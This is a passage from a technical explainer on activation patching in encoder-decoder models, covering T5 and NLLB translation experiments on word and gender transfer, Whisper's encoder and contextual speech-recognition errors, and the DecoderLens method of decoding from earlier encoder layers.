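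The two translations may first differ before the word of interest. "The dog is sleeping" and "The cat is sleeping" become "Der Hund schläft" and "Die Katze schläft", which differ at the article, so a measurement there shows whether the patch changed the article. Replacing the cat with a bird is better, because "Der Vogel schläft" has the same article as "Der Hund schläft". Forcing "Die" and measuring at the noun doesn't solve the problem, because "Die" already makes "Hund" very unlikely. If two German words share their first token, the measurement belongs at the second token.

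If the decoder writes freely, the result mixes two effects. Let $H$ and $p$ be the recipient's encoder output and prefix, $H'$ the patched encoder output, and $p'$ the prefix that the patched model writes for itself. With $D$ again standing for the decoder's logits, the change at a later output position is

$$D(H',p') - D(H,p) = \big[D(H',p) - D(H,p)\big] + \big[D(H',p') - D(H',p)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the patch with the prefix held fixed, and the second is the effect of the changed prefix. A patch that turned "Der" into "Die" would make "Katze" more likely as the next word, even if it contained no other information about the animal. Scoring the patched model on both prefixes separates the two effects, as long as neither translation has gained a word that shifts its output positions out of line with the other's.

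Studying behaviour that extends over a whole output, such as a switch of language or endless repetition, still requires letting the model generate freely. For open-ended tasks with no reference answer, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) samples a response from the model and then patches a run on that response. In an encoder-decoder, the experimenter could save one generated output and force it as the prefix in all runs.

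### Choosing a measure

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because it is unaffected by components that raise the logits of both candidate words equally. However, a patch can improve the logit difference just by disrupting the computation. In the earlier example, the difference was 4 in the donor run and −3 in the recipient run. A patch that only disrupted the computation and left "gut" and "neu" with equal logits would bring the difference to 0, for a recovered share of 3/7, or 0.43. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two words separately as well.

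Probability is harder to interpret because the effect of a change in a logit depends on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the corrupted run gave the right name an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than that, and Zhang and Nanda missed a head known to hurt performance. The choice of measure also affected where information seemed to be. In GPT-2 XL with word replacement, the effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

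If the translations differ in several tokens, the experimenter can score each complete translation $y$ instead:

$$S(y \mid H) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, H).$$

The measure is then the donor translation's score minus the recipient translation's score, each computed with its own forced prefix. Longer translations tend to have lower scores, but computing the recovered share involves subtracting the recipient run's value, which removes most of that baseline difference.

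Speech researchers often use word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. A low error rate against the donor's transcript shows that the patch transferred the donor's content, while a high error rate against the recipient's shows only that something changed. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. If a patch makes the model repeat itself and add 20 words to a ten-word transcript, the error rate is 200%, and the average over 20 transcripts is 10% even if the other 19 are perfect. The median is therefore worth reporting too.

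The share of outputs that change is easy to understand, but it doesn't distinguish a correct switch to "Das ist gut" from a harmless rewording or nonsense. Separate shares for outputs that match the donor's, the recipient's or neither are more informative. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that all-or-nothing measures can miss a head that contributes to an answer but isn't enough to change it. They consider such measures better for testing a finished hypothesis than for exploring.

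### Controls

A simple check of the code is to patch a run with its own activations, which should change nothing. Patching from an unrelated sentence tests whether an effect is specific. If the state at "train" in "The train is late" lowers the logit of "neu" as much as the state at "good" does, the patch is probably lowering it by damaging the run. If the logit of "gut" rises only with the "good" donor, that is better evidence that the patch transferred the adjective. A different sentence containing "good" should also raise it, unless the effect depended on something else in the original donor sentence.

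If patching ten selected attention heads changes the translation, the experimenter should compare the effect with a baseline from patching many random sets of ten heads in the same layers. The experimenter should also select the heads on one group of sentences and test them on another, because the standard T5 has 144 cross-attention heads, and the largest of that many noisy effects can look impressive by chance.

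Knowing the effect of each head does not reveal whether it depends on the others. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that when an experimenter patches an early head, a later head recomputes its output, and when the experimenter patches the later head, the early one keeps its original value. Neither run sets the two independently. Write $a$ and $b$ for the original outputs of the early and late heads, $a'$ and $b'$ for their replacements, and $y$ for the resulting logit difference. The test is then

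$$\big[y(a',b') - y(a',b)\big] - \big[y(a,b') - y(a,b)\big].$$

A result of zero means replacing $b$ has the same effect whether or not $a$ has changed. For two connected heads in GPT-2 small, Kadu and colleagues found a median change of only 2.62% of the effect's typical size, though they treat this as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The test would be useful for cross-attention heads in different decoder layers, since the query in layer 8 depends on the output of cross-attention in layer 5.

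### Software and caching

Researchers usually patch models with hooks, functions that run whenever the model calls a chosen component and can store or replace its output. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedEncoderDecoder* implements T5 with hooks on its main activations. It takes the source tokens, the source mask and the decoder prefix as separate inputs. In the TransformerLens (2024) source code, a single hook on `encoder_final_ln` patches $H$ for the whole decoder. The shortcuts `W_K` and `W_V` collect only self-attention matrices, so the experimenter has to read the cross-attention matrices from the individual decoder layers. The 2024 code describes T5 support as experimental.

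TransformerBridge, which wraps the original Hugging Face model instead of reimplementing it, is the recommended choice for new projects in TransformerLens version 3. Two of its defaults can cause trouble here. If the experimenter doesn't supply a decoder prefix, the code uses the source tokens, shifted by one place. T5 would then continue an English prefix, with no error message. The code also pads batches of strings on the left, so "new" may have a different position number in a batch than on its own.

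Caching the cross-attention keys and values causes another problem during free generation, because the model computes them only at the first step. Keras' *CachedMultiHeadAttention layer*, for example, can reuse the stored keys and values and ignore new input. As Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) explain in *pyvene*, a hook fires each time the model calls its component. A hook on the cross-attention key projection therefore fires only for the first output token, while a hook on the queries fires at every step.

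If the hook replaces the keys at the first step, the replacements stay in the cache and affect the whole output. A hook meant to change the keys only from the fifth word onwards does nothing. Caching can also make position numbers wrong. The decoder receives only the newest token at each step, so the third prefix position is no longer in the input for a hook to select.

Hugging Face's `generate()` function, which runs Whisper, uses caching by default. Setting `use_cache=False` makes the model recompute the keys at every step. The `generate()` method of HookedEncoderDecoder does not cache them. With a forced prefix, the experimenter can avoid caching because a single decoder pass gives the logits for every output position.

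### A complete experiment

The following procedure looks for the encoder states that determine how a model translates one word.

1. Collect pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have the same number of tokens. Set half of them aside for testing.
2. Translate both sentences without a patch and keep the pairs that the model translates correctly. Find the first token where the translations differ, and save the shared prefix and the two competing tokens.
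3. Run the donor and recipient with that prefix. Store the donor's encoder states and record both logit differences. Drop pairs where these are nearly equal, since the recovered share would divide by a number close to zero.
4. Check that patching the recipient with its own states changes nothing and that replacing all its encoder states with the donor's reproduces the donor's logits.
5. Patch one position and layer at a time. Record the recovered share and the separate logits of the two words.
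6. Repeat the patches with an unrelated donor, and then with the original donor and recipient swapped.
7. Average the results by the role of each position, such as the changed word or the word after it. Select the strongest sites and compare them with random sites on the test sentences.
8. Let the model write complete translations with the selected patches in place. Count how many match the donor's translation, the recipient's or neither.

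## Changing encoder states in translation models

French possessives agree in gender with the noun they modify, while English "his" and "her" agree with the possessor. In "L'actrice a terminé son travail" ("The actress has finished her work"), *son* agrees with the masculine noun *travail* and would be the same if the subject were an actor. A translation model therefore has to use the gender of the French subject to choose "her" near the end of the English sentence.

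In *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used this mismatch for an early patching experiment on a transformer translation model. They built 3,394 French sentences on the pattern "[determiner] [occupation] a terminé son travail", half feminine and half masculine. In about 53% of the sentences, both the determiner and the noun show the gender (*la couturière*, *le couturier*). In others, only the determiner shows it (*la cinéaste*, *le cinéaste*) or only the noun does (*l'assistante*, *l'assistant*). The remaining 8%, such as those with *l'artiste*, don't show it. Each of these appears twice, once with "her" and once with "his" as the expected translation of *son*.

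Information about the subject's gender could reach the English pronoun in at least three ways. When the decoder predicts the pronoun, its cross-attention could read the gender from the encoder states of the French subject, or from the state at *son* if the encoder has copied it there. The decoder could also have read the gender earlier, while generating "The actress", and stored it in its own states, where self-attention can retrieve it.

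### What the probes found

The researchers trained their own model, with six encoder and six decoder layers, eight heads per layer and about 77 million parameters. It did poorly, choosing the right pronoun for 78.5% of the masculine sentences and 26.3% of the feminine ones. Even when both the determiner and the noun were feminine, it wrote "her" only a third of the time. The European Commission's eTranslation system got 90.9% of all the sentences right, so the sentences themselves don't explain the model's low scores. In the training data, *son* corresponded to "his" about three times as often as to "her", and 29% of the occupations never appeared.

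To see where the model holds the gender, Wisniewski and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a single internal vector. These are the probes' accuracies for the words after the subject, in percent:

| Encoder layer | a | terminé | son | travail | full stop | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4 | 75.1 | 80.6 | 76.4 | 59.5 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 89.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 82.0 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
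| 6 | 91.0 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 85.1 |

Probes trained on random labels scored around 50%. A perfect probe could reach only about 96%, because it would have to guess on the sentences with no visible gender. Most of the available gender information is therefore present by the last layer at every position tested, including the full stop.

The decoder gave similar results. A probe on its state for "the", the first English word, reached 89.5% accuracy in layer 1 and 92.0% in layer 2, although "the" is the same for both genders. Across all output tokens, accuracy rose from 71.6% in the first layer to 84.7% in the last.

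### Replacing the state at *son*

High probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information, so Wisniewski and colleagues also patched the encoder output. They replaced the row of $H$ at *son*, kept the other rows, and let the model generate the translation freely. The feminine replacement came from "la pharmacienne a terminé son travail" and the masculine one from "le facteur a terminé son travail", both of which the model translates correctly. A third, neutral replacement was the average of the rows at *son* across the balanced test set.

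| Vector at *son* | "her" | "his" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.4% | 57.1% | 29.5% |
| Feminine | 17.3% | 56.8% | 25.9% |
| Neutral | 13.2% | 57.4% | 29.4% |
| Masculine | 13.8% | 57.0% | 29.2% |

Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that the patch had little if any effect, and that the choice of pronoun must depend on more than the state at *son*. This result and their probes led them to propose that gender information takes several pathways, but the patch tested only one of them. They probed the decoder's states but report no patch there, and they did not patch the French subject.

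The effect of the feminine patch looks larger when compared with what was possible. The model writes "her" for only 26.3% of feminine sentences. Giving every masculine sentence all the encoder states of its feminine counterpart would therefore raise the overall share of "her" to only about 26%, a gain of 13 points. The patch at *son* achieved 3.9 points, nearly a third of that. (The donor may flatter this result, since it came from a sentence the model gets right.)

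The figures for "his" suggest the opposite. Their breakdown by sentence type implies that the model writes "his" for about 36% of feminine sentences, so the full replacement would have reduced the share of "his" by about 21 points. The patch reduced it by only 0.3 points, so on balance the added uses of "her" came from translations that had used "its", "their" or no possessive.

The experiment was also not very sensitive. It counted pronouns in the output, so it missed any logit shift too small to change the word. It also included every sentence, even though the model got most of the feminine ones wrong without a patch. Restricting it to pairs the model translates correctly in both genders would have left far fewer sentences but made the test clearer.

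### Why one position may have little effect

A model can use gender heavily and still respond weakly to a patch at one position. Suppose cross-attention reads the source with weights $a_j$, and each row of $H$ carries a gender signal $g_j$, which is 1 for feminine and −1 for masculine. Let the logit of "her" minus the logit of "his" be

$$LD = -2 + 3\sum_j a_j g_j.$$

The −2 stands for a built-in preference for "his". If every row is feminine, $LD$ is 1 and the model outputs "her". If every row is masculine, $LD$ is −5 and it outputs "his". These numbers are made up, and a real decoder has many heads and layers.

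Suppose *son* receives a tenth of the attention. Patching a feminine *son* into the masculine sentence raises $LD$ from −5 to −4.4, and patching a masculine *son* into the feminine sentence lowers it from 1 to 0.4. The recovered share is 0.1 in both directions, but neither patch changes the written pronoun. To turn "his" into "her", the patch would have to cover rows with more than 83% of the attention, while 17% is enough to turn "her" into "his".

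The location of the patch also matters. Patching $H$ at *son* changes only that row, so the decoder can still get the original gender from the other rows.

A weak effect could also mean that the decoder ignores *son*. Patching larger groups of rows would help tell these explanations apart. If patching only the subject's rows switches the pronoun, the copy at *son* is unnecessary. If the switch requires patching both the subject's rows and the remaining rows, the model combines evidence from both.

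A path patch could then test whether the decoder reads gender directly from $H$ when it predicts the pronoun or uses gender already stored in its own states. In one run, the experimenter would give the donor's $H$ to cross-attention only at the position that predicts the pronoun. In another run, the experimenter would give it only at the earlier prefix positions.

### Information from the source and from the prefix

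In *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022) compared the translation model with a language model instead of using patching. The language model had the same dimensions as the translation model's decoder and was trained on only the English half of the data. Both models received a forced English prefix such as "The baker has finished", but the language model received no French. The researchers then recorded the probability of each pronoun.

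| French subject | Model | "his" | "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine determiner and noun | Language model | 0.158 | 0.022 |
| Masculine determiner and noun | Translation model | 0.589 | 0.037 |
| Feminine determiner and noun | Language model | 0.158 | 0.022 |
| Feminine determiner and noun | Translation model | 0.278 | 0.216 |

Given only the English words, the model makes "his" about seven times as likely as "her". Access to the French raises the probability of both pronouns, partly because *son* signals that a possessive is coming. A feminine subject makes "her" much more likely, but on average still slightly less likely than "his".

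Only 5.5% of the English sentences have a gendered noun such as "actress", so the prefix is nearly always the same for both genders. Comparing a feminine with a masculine source is then equivalent to replacing all of $H$ while holding the prefix fixed. This replacement raises the probability of "her" from 0.037 to 0.216 and more than halves that of "his". The model therefore uses gender from the source, so the weak effect of the patch at *son* is harder to explain as a general failure to use gender.

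The comparison separates the influence of the source from that of the English words. It does not show whether the decoder got the gender directly through cross-attention at the pronoun or had read it earlier and stored it at "The baker", because the language model lacks both routes. The two models were also trained separately, which may explain some of the difference. Wisniewski and colleagues mention masking all the source words in the translation model as a simpler alternative.

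They also varied the French sentences. Adding an adjective that always shows gender (*française* or *français*) raised last-layer probe accuracy to between 97% and 100%. Replacing the determiner with *chaque* ("each"), which is the same for both genders, lowered it to about 70%. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because about a third of the sentences then showed no gender, so even a perfect probe would have scored about 84%.

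The model predicted the correct pronoun less reliably for rare words. When the feminine occupation was a single token, "her" had an average probability of 0.315 and "his" 0.232. When the tokenizer split it into four or more pieces, "her" fell to 0.176 and "his" rose to 0.289. Averages over all the occupations therefore combine words whose gender the model handles well with words for which it mostly defaults to "his".

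The researchers trace the preference for "his" partly to training. The model can often predict "his" correctly without using the French source, so those examples do little to train it to use the source. Adding a penalty for choosing the wrong possessive raised accuracy on feminine sentences by 2 to 3 points and hardly changed it on masculine ones. A larger model, mBART, was right for 60.6% of sentences with a feminine determiner and noun, compared with 33.1% for the researchers' own model, so it would be a better subject for the patching experiment.

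### Attention heads and German pronouns

Gender information can take a different route when the target language marks gender on nouns. English "it" becomes German *er* if it refers to a chair (*der Stuhl*) but *sie* if it refers to a lamp (*die Lampe*). In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in OPUS-MT and a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB. They fine-tuned the models to translate a sentence together with the sentences before it, which often contain the noun that "it" refers to.

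Their test gives the model several German translations that differ only in the pronoun and checks whether the correct one gets the highest score. The unmodified context-aware models were right in 78% to 79% of cases. The researchers then changed the attention weights of one head at a time. To make a head give a total weight $C$ to a chosen set $X$ of tokens, they set the score of each token in $X$ to

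$$\tilde{s} = \log\left(\frac{C}{|X|(1-C)}\sum_{k \notin X} e^{s_k}\right).$$

The other scores don't change, so the other tokens share the remaining weight in their original proportions. With $C = 0.01$ the chosen tokens get almost none of the head's attention, and with $C = 0.99$ they get almost all of it. This method needs no donor run, unlike patching the attention weights.

The researchers tried this on every head. The table shows the main results for English to German.

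| Attention | OPUS-MT | NLLB |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder: from "it" to the English noun | Suppressing head 1 in layer 6 lowered accuracy. Strengthening head 8 in layer 2 added up to 2 points. | Head 4 in layer 12 attended to the noun, but changing it had no effect. |
| Cross-attention: from the German pronoun to "it" or the English noun | Several heads attended to "it", but only heads 1 and 2 in layer 5 affected accuracy. Strengthening attention to the noun helped in head 8 of layer 5. | Most of the heads that attended to "it" had little effect. Strengthening head 15 in layer 8 helped. |
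| Decoder self-attention: from the German pronoun to the German noun | Suppressing one head cost more than 10 points, and strengthening it added more than 5. | Strengthening head 3 in layer 10 added almost 3 points, and head 12 in layer 9 added about 3. |

The largest effects were in the decoder, which makes sense for this task. English "chair" has no grammatical gender, so the right pronoun depends on which German noun the translator chose, and the German text already written is the most direct evidence of that choice. In the French-to-English sentences, the prefix rarely shows gender, so the model has to get it from the source. The two results are compatible, and neither establishes a general route by which gender information travels through translation models.

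Mąka and colleagues supplied the correct German context in every test. In normal use, the model would rely on its own earlier translation, which could contain the wrong noun. Some of the small gains may also be due to chance, because NLLB alone has 576 attention heads and the researchers tested many of them for more than one relation. However, fine-tuning the most promising OPUS-MT heads to attend to the relevant words improved accuracy by up to 5 points without reducing translation quality.

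### The gap in recent work

As of December 2026, very little activation patching seems to have been published on dedicated encoder-decoder translation models such as NLLB and Marian. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) examined how OPUS-MT, NLLB and mBART handle gender when translating from English to Italian, but they measured attention weights and left activation patching for future work. The group's later causal study, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), uses decoder-only models.

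Recent patching work on translation has concentrated on these models. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave them five example translations followed by a new sentence to translate. They corrupted the examples in two ways, either putting the translations into a mixture of other languages or replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then inserted each head's average output from clean prompts into the corrupted run and measured whether the correct next token became more likely.

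In each case only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total. The heads that restored the target language were mostly different from those that restored the task of giving an equivalent sentence. Of the heads in the top 5% for at least one of these functions, only 13% were in the top 5% for both. Ablating 1% of the language heads made the model lose track of the target language when translating out of English. When translating into English, it still wrote English but translated less well.

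Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used path patching to study single-word translation in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*. Their prompts had the form "English: cloud - Chinese:", with the target language's name written in Chinese. The corrupted prompts replaced that name with "Nothing". In Llama 2 7B, patching changed the logit of the correct translation by more than 1% for fewer than 5% of heads. Ablating these heads sharply reduced accuracy, while ablating random heads changed it by no more than 2 points.

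### What the comparison can show

These results don't support the conclusion that translation is concentrated in a few places in decoder-only models and spread out in encoder-decoders. Wisniewski and colleagues found gender at many *positions*, mostly with probes, while Lasnier and Zhang counted *heads* with causal effects. Both patterns can occur in one model if a few heads read information that is available at many positions. Mąka and colleagues also found only a handful of influential heads in OPUS-MT, an encoder-decoder. The percentages also depend on the chosen cut-off, such as Zhang's 1% threshold.

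The decoder-only studies also did not test the transfer of meaning. The sentence or word to be translated was the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so patching could not identify heads that only carry its content. Lasnier and colleagues did not find heads that another group had identified as matching output words to source words, and they attribute this to the different aim. Four of the five most important heads in Zhang and colleagues' study fell into Lasnier's language group, as expected after corrupting the language name. Zhang's most important head had almost no effect in Lasnier's test.

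The designs even differ in how they set the target language. NLLB receives it as the first token of its decoder prefix, and many OPUS-MT models translate into only one language. These models don't need to send the target language through cross-attention, so Lasnier's language heads may have no counterpart in them.

The study by Manna and colleagues is closest in subject to the French experiment. They used English sentences in which "he" or "she" determines the gender of an occupation in Italian, French or Spanish, and kept only the pairs that the model translated correctly. They then ablated the heads that attended most to the pronoun. In TowerInstruct, a translation model based on Llama 2, ablating 4 to 6 of the 1,024 heads changed 74% to 79% of feminine forms to masculine, but at most 9.5% of masculine forms to feminine. Two other models showed the same asymmetry with smaller effects. Ablating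 random heads had almost no effect.

A masculine default would produce this asymmetry, as in the made-up formula above, where "her" is much easier to break than "his". Manna and colleagues caution that they selected heads by direct attention to the pronoun, so they could have missed gender information that travels through intermediate positions. Their ablations show that a few heads matter for feminine forms in these models, but not whether an encoder-decoder would need fewer or more. To find out, researchers could run the same sentence pairs through NLLB and TowerInstruct, patch each model's heads with activations from the opposite-gender sentence, and measure the logit difference at the same article.

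## Whisper's encoder: patching with noise and decoding from earlier layers

A speech recognizer can use the rest of a sentence to choose between words that sound alike. This usually helps, but it can also lead the recognizer to replace an unexpected word with a more likely one. Glazer and colleagues used such mistakes to test the common assumption that Whisper's encoder processes only sound and its decoder supplies the knowledge of which words go together.

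### The contextual-error experiment

The researchers generated 700 sentences with a text-to-speech program. Each contains a word that is unlikely in context but sounds like a likely one, such as "lice" in "white lice", where a listener would expect "rice". Whisper large-v3 wrote the expected word instead in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251, with no other mistakes in those transcripts.

Glazer and colleagues then reran the failed sentences while patching components of the encoder or decoder with activations from white noise. For most of the errors, this made the model transcribe the spoken word correctly.

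| | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual errors | 153 | 251 |
| Restored by patching | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Restored through the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Restored through the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

White noise contains no trace of "lice", so the patch can't have supplied the word. It may have weakened whatever favoured "rice", so that the output followed the sound of the recording. Encoder patches corrected slightly more errors than decoder patches did, and Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder itself favours words that fit the context, which can override the sound.

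### What "restored" means

Glazer and colleagues do not define "restored" in the preprint, its appendix, or the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026. For Whisper, 130 and 126 add up to far more than the total of 136, so many errors must appear in both counts. If the total includes every error restored through either stack, the overlap is 120. The researchers therefore tried more than one patch on each error, and they probably counted an error as restored if any patch worked.

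With enough attempts, even an unreliable patch will often succeed at least once. Whisper's encoder has 32 layers with a self-attention and an MLP sublayer in each, which makes 64 patch sites before counting individual heads. If each patch had an independent 3% chance of restoring the word, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{64} \approx 0.86,$$

about the same as the reported 85%. Real patches are not independent, and the success rate per patch may have been much higher. But the published figure can't distinguish a few components that reliably carry the expectation from many patches that each flip the word now and then.

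The choice of sentences also favours a high score because every transcript started out wrong. A patch that changed words at random could correct some of them but could not make a correct one wrong. "Lice" and "rice" were probably both strong candidates, so a small disturbance might be enough to swap them.

A simple control would use recordings in which the speaker actually says "white rice". If the same patches turned "rice" into "lice" just as often, they would be swapping similar words rather than removing a bias. Glazer and colleagues report no such control, and they don't say what the patches did to the 547 sentences without a contextual error. They also don't report the blend strength $\alpha$, which their formula allows to exceed 1. If $\alpha$ were 1.5, the patch would add 1.5 times the noise activation and subtract half the original activation, which is a stronger intervention than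 full replacement.

### Where the expectation could come from

Even if the patches did weaken a preference for "rice", that preference could have arisen in either the encoder or the decoder. Encoder self-attention could have pulled the states at the spoken word towards "rice", which is how Glazer and colleagues interpret the result. Alternatively, the encoder could have represented every word accurately, and the decoder could have inferred "rice" from the surrounding words. Noise in the encoder would then degrade its representations of those words, leaving the decoder with less evidence for "rice". The earlier words are also in the decoder prefix, but the later ones reach the decoder only through $H$.

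The decoder patches corrected 126 of the 153 errors without changing $H$, which shows that any bias in the encoder was usually incomplete. Except where a patch produced the right word by chance, $H$ must have retained enough of the word's sound in those sentences for the decoder to write it correctly.

Qwen2-Audio provides another check. Glazer and colleagues describe its encoder as a copy of Whisper large-v3's, frozen during training. If so, both models compute the same $H$ from the same recording. Qwen2-Audio made 98 more contextual errors than Whisper, so at least 98 of its errors were on sentences where Whisper made none. On those sentences, the difference must have arisen after the encoder.

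Encoder patches fixed 171 of Qwen2-Audio's errors, 18 more than Whisper made in total. At least 18 of the fixed errors must therefore have been in sentences where Whisper's decoder received the same $H$ but didn't make the mistake. The encoder may still have favoured the expected word in these sentences, but fixing an error with an encoder patch doesn't establish that the encoder caused it.

This argument depends on the encoder having stayed frozen while Qwen2-Audio was trained. If training changed the encoder's weights, the two models would not share the same $H$.

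The comparison provides less evidence about cross-attention. Qwen2-Audio's decoder processes the audio like a prompt, so it could rebuild a contextual expectation at the audio positions after a patch in the encoder. This might explain the model's lower restoration rate. However, Qwen2-Audio also uses a pretrained language model as its decoder and has about 8.2 billion parameters, compared with Whisper's 1.5 billion. Any of these differences could affect both the number of errors and how easily a patch corrects them.

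### Meaning in the encoder states

Glazer and colleagues support their conclusion with probes for meaning. They synthesized speech for 50 terms from each of 11 categories, including fruits, clothing and countries, using consistent voice settings. They then averaged the encoder states over time and trained linear probes to distinguish between pairs of categories. Average accuracy was highest in the last layer, at 85.6%, but some pairs were already fairly easy to separate in layers 18 to 21.

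The details of this experiment are inconsistent. The main text gives 66 category pairs and the appendix 47, but 11 categories form 55 pairs. According to the appendix, the probes also used 768-dimensional vectors, but the states of Whisper large-v3 have 1,280 dimensions. The test sets were probably small, since accuracies such as 93.3% and 96.7% correspond to 28 and 29 correct answers out of 30.

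Sound could also have helped the probes. Many country names end in "-ia" and many professions in "-er" or "-ist", so a classifier can do fairly well without information about meaning. Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) controlled for pronunciation in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*. They tested whether encoder states could be used to match a spoken sentence to its translation in another language. In the final layers of encoders trained for speech translation, matching remained far above chance without help from similar-sounding words. Whisper learned to translate as well as transcribe, so its encoder plausibly represents meaning.

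But representing a word's meaning is different from predicting the word from context. Glazer's probes used isolated terms, so they can't show whether "white" changes the encoder's representation of "lice". *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing this by using phrases such as "pick up". Representations in both Whisper's encoder and decoder varied with how predictable the phrase was, much as in text-only language models, but this is only a correlation.

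Other evidence suggests a larger role for the decoder. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) examines French words such as *livre* and *livres*, which sound the same in the singular and plural. A recognizer has to use a nearby word, such as the determiner, to spell them correctly. Encoder-only speech models incorporated these cues into their encoder representations, but in encoder-decoder models this happened mostly in the decoder.

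Human listeners tend to hear an ambiguous sound as whichever consonant makes a real word. Dawid (2026), in a bachelor's thesis, looked for the same bias in speech models and found only a weak and unstable version of it in the encoder-only model wav2vec2. Whisper's encoder had sharper boundaries between sound categories than wav2vec2's, but this is not evidence that it prefers real words.

These findings are compatible with an encoder that represents some meaning and context but leaves many decisions to the decoder. They don't support a strict division in which the encoder handles sound and the decoder handles language, and they don't show that Whisper's encoder caused the "rice" errors.

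### Letting the decoder read an earlier layer

Another way to study the encoder is to skip its last layers and see what the decoder outputs. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for encoder-decoders, and Glazer and colleagues later used it on Whisper under the name Encoder Lens.

The method replaces all of $H$ with the states from an earlier layer of the same run. With $N$ for the encoder's final normalization, the decoder computes

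$$D\big(N(E^l(x)),\, p\big) \quad \text{instead of} \quad D\big(G_l(E^l(x)),\, p\big).$$

The expression on the right describes an ordinary run. The one on the left skips the remaining encoder layers, so its result can vary with depth, unlike that of the sweep over whole encoder states. In T5 and Whisper, skipping these layers is the same as setting the output of every later encoder sublayer to zero.

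Keeping the normalization matters. Glazer and colleagues found that without it, Whisper's decoder struggled to produce coherent text.

Langedijk and colleagues first tried the method on Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They asked three sizes of the model for the capitals of all 193 United Nations member states. When the country names were capitalized, each model answered more accurately from one of its intermediate layers than from its last. With lowercase names, the last layer was best. The researchers suggest that tokenization might explain the difference, because 188 of the lowercase names split into several tokens, compared with 87 of the capitalized ones. The model may need more layers to combine the pieces of a name before it can retrieve the capital.

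In one example, the question was "What is the capital of Colombia?" The decoder repeated the question when it read layer 8 and answered correctly when it read layer 12. It wrote "Colombians are a very friendly people" when it read layer 16 and "Buenos Aires" when it read layer 19. It answered correctly again when it read layer 24, the last layer.

They also trained a small model, with six encoder layers and six decoder layers, to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. When the decoder used the output of encoder layer 3, it could already solve simple conjunctions, where each variable can be read off separately, but it failed on formulas with "exclusive or", which require comparing two variables. For "not $d$ or not $a$, but not both", it made both variables false, as if each negated variable could be handled alone. With the output of layer 4, it solved this formula correctly.

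When the decoder of the translation model NLLB read early encoder layers, it produced fluent sentences with little connection to the source. From layer 1, it turned an English sentence about a man named Siminoff appearing on the shopping channel QVC into a French sentence about taking a break in a conversation. From layer 5, it produced a French sentence about Siminoff appearing on the television channel QVC in 2017. The word "shopping" appeared at layer 7, and "late" in "late 2017" only at layer 11 of 12. Translation quality generally rose sharply halfway through the encoder, but not for translations into Xhosa and Zulu.

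### Blank and invented transcripts

Langedijk and colleagues also tested three smaller Whisper models on 100 recordings in each of nine languages. In Whisper medium, which has 24 encoder layers, decoding from any of the first seven usually gave an empty transcript. For the recording "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy", layers 8 to 14 gave unrelated text, such as "tornado" and "tony i am glad you are here". Layer 15 gave the whole sentence with "news" in place of "in use", and layer 21 gave "in use" correctly. On average, usable transcripts appeared at earlier layers than usable English translations.

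Glazer and colleagues ran the procedure on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese, using Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio, and the two decoders responded very differently.

| Encoder layer read | Whisper's decoder | Qwen2-Audio's decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 22 | Mostly nothing or punctuation | Mostly stock phrases |
| About 20 to 27 | Sometimes fluent text that starts like the recording and then departs from it | Mostly stock phrases and unrelated text |
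| About 27 to 30 | Repetition, most often at layer 30 | Increasingly accurate transcripts |
| 31 and 32 | Fluent, correct transcripts | Accurate transcripts |

One English recording begins "Yes, I need repose. Many things have agitated me today", but Whisper's decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom" when decoding from layer 26. For another recording, decoding from layer 30 produced "They worry me" over and over, while layer 31 gave the full passage with only one name spelled differently from the final transcript. About 60% of the samples showed repetition.

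Qwen2-Audio's most common stock phrase was "Kids are talking by the door", which appeared for at least one layer in 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever the language. Glazer and colleagues suspect that the model memorized it from RAVDESS, a set of emotional speech recordings. They describe the last five layers as reliably accurate, but in their Spanish example, layer 28 gave a mixture of Spanish and English about being sad and lonely, layer 29 gave part of the passage, and layer 30 gave nearly all of it.

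### Missing information or an unfamiliar format

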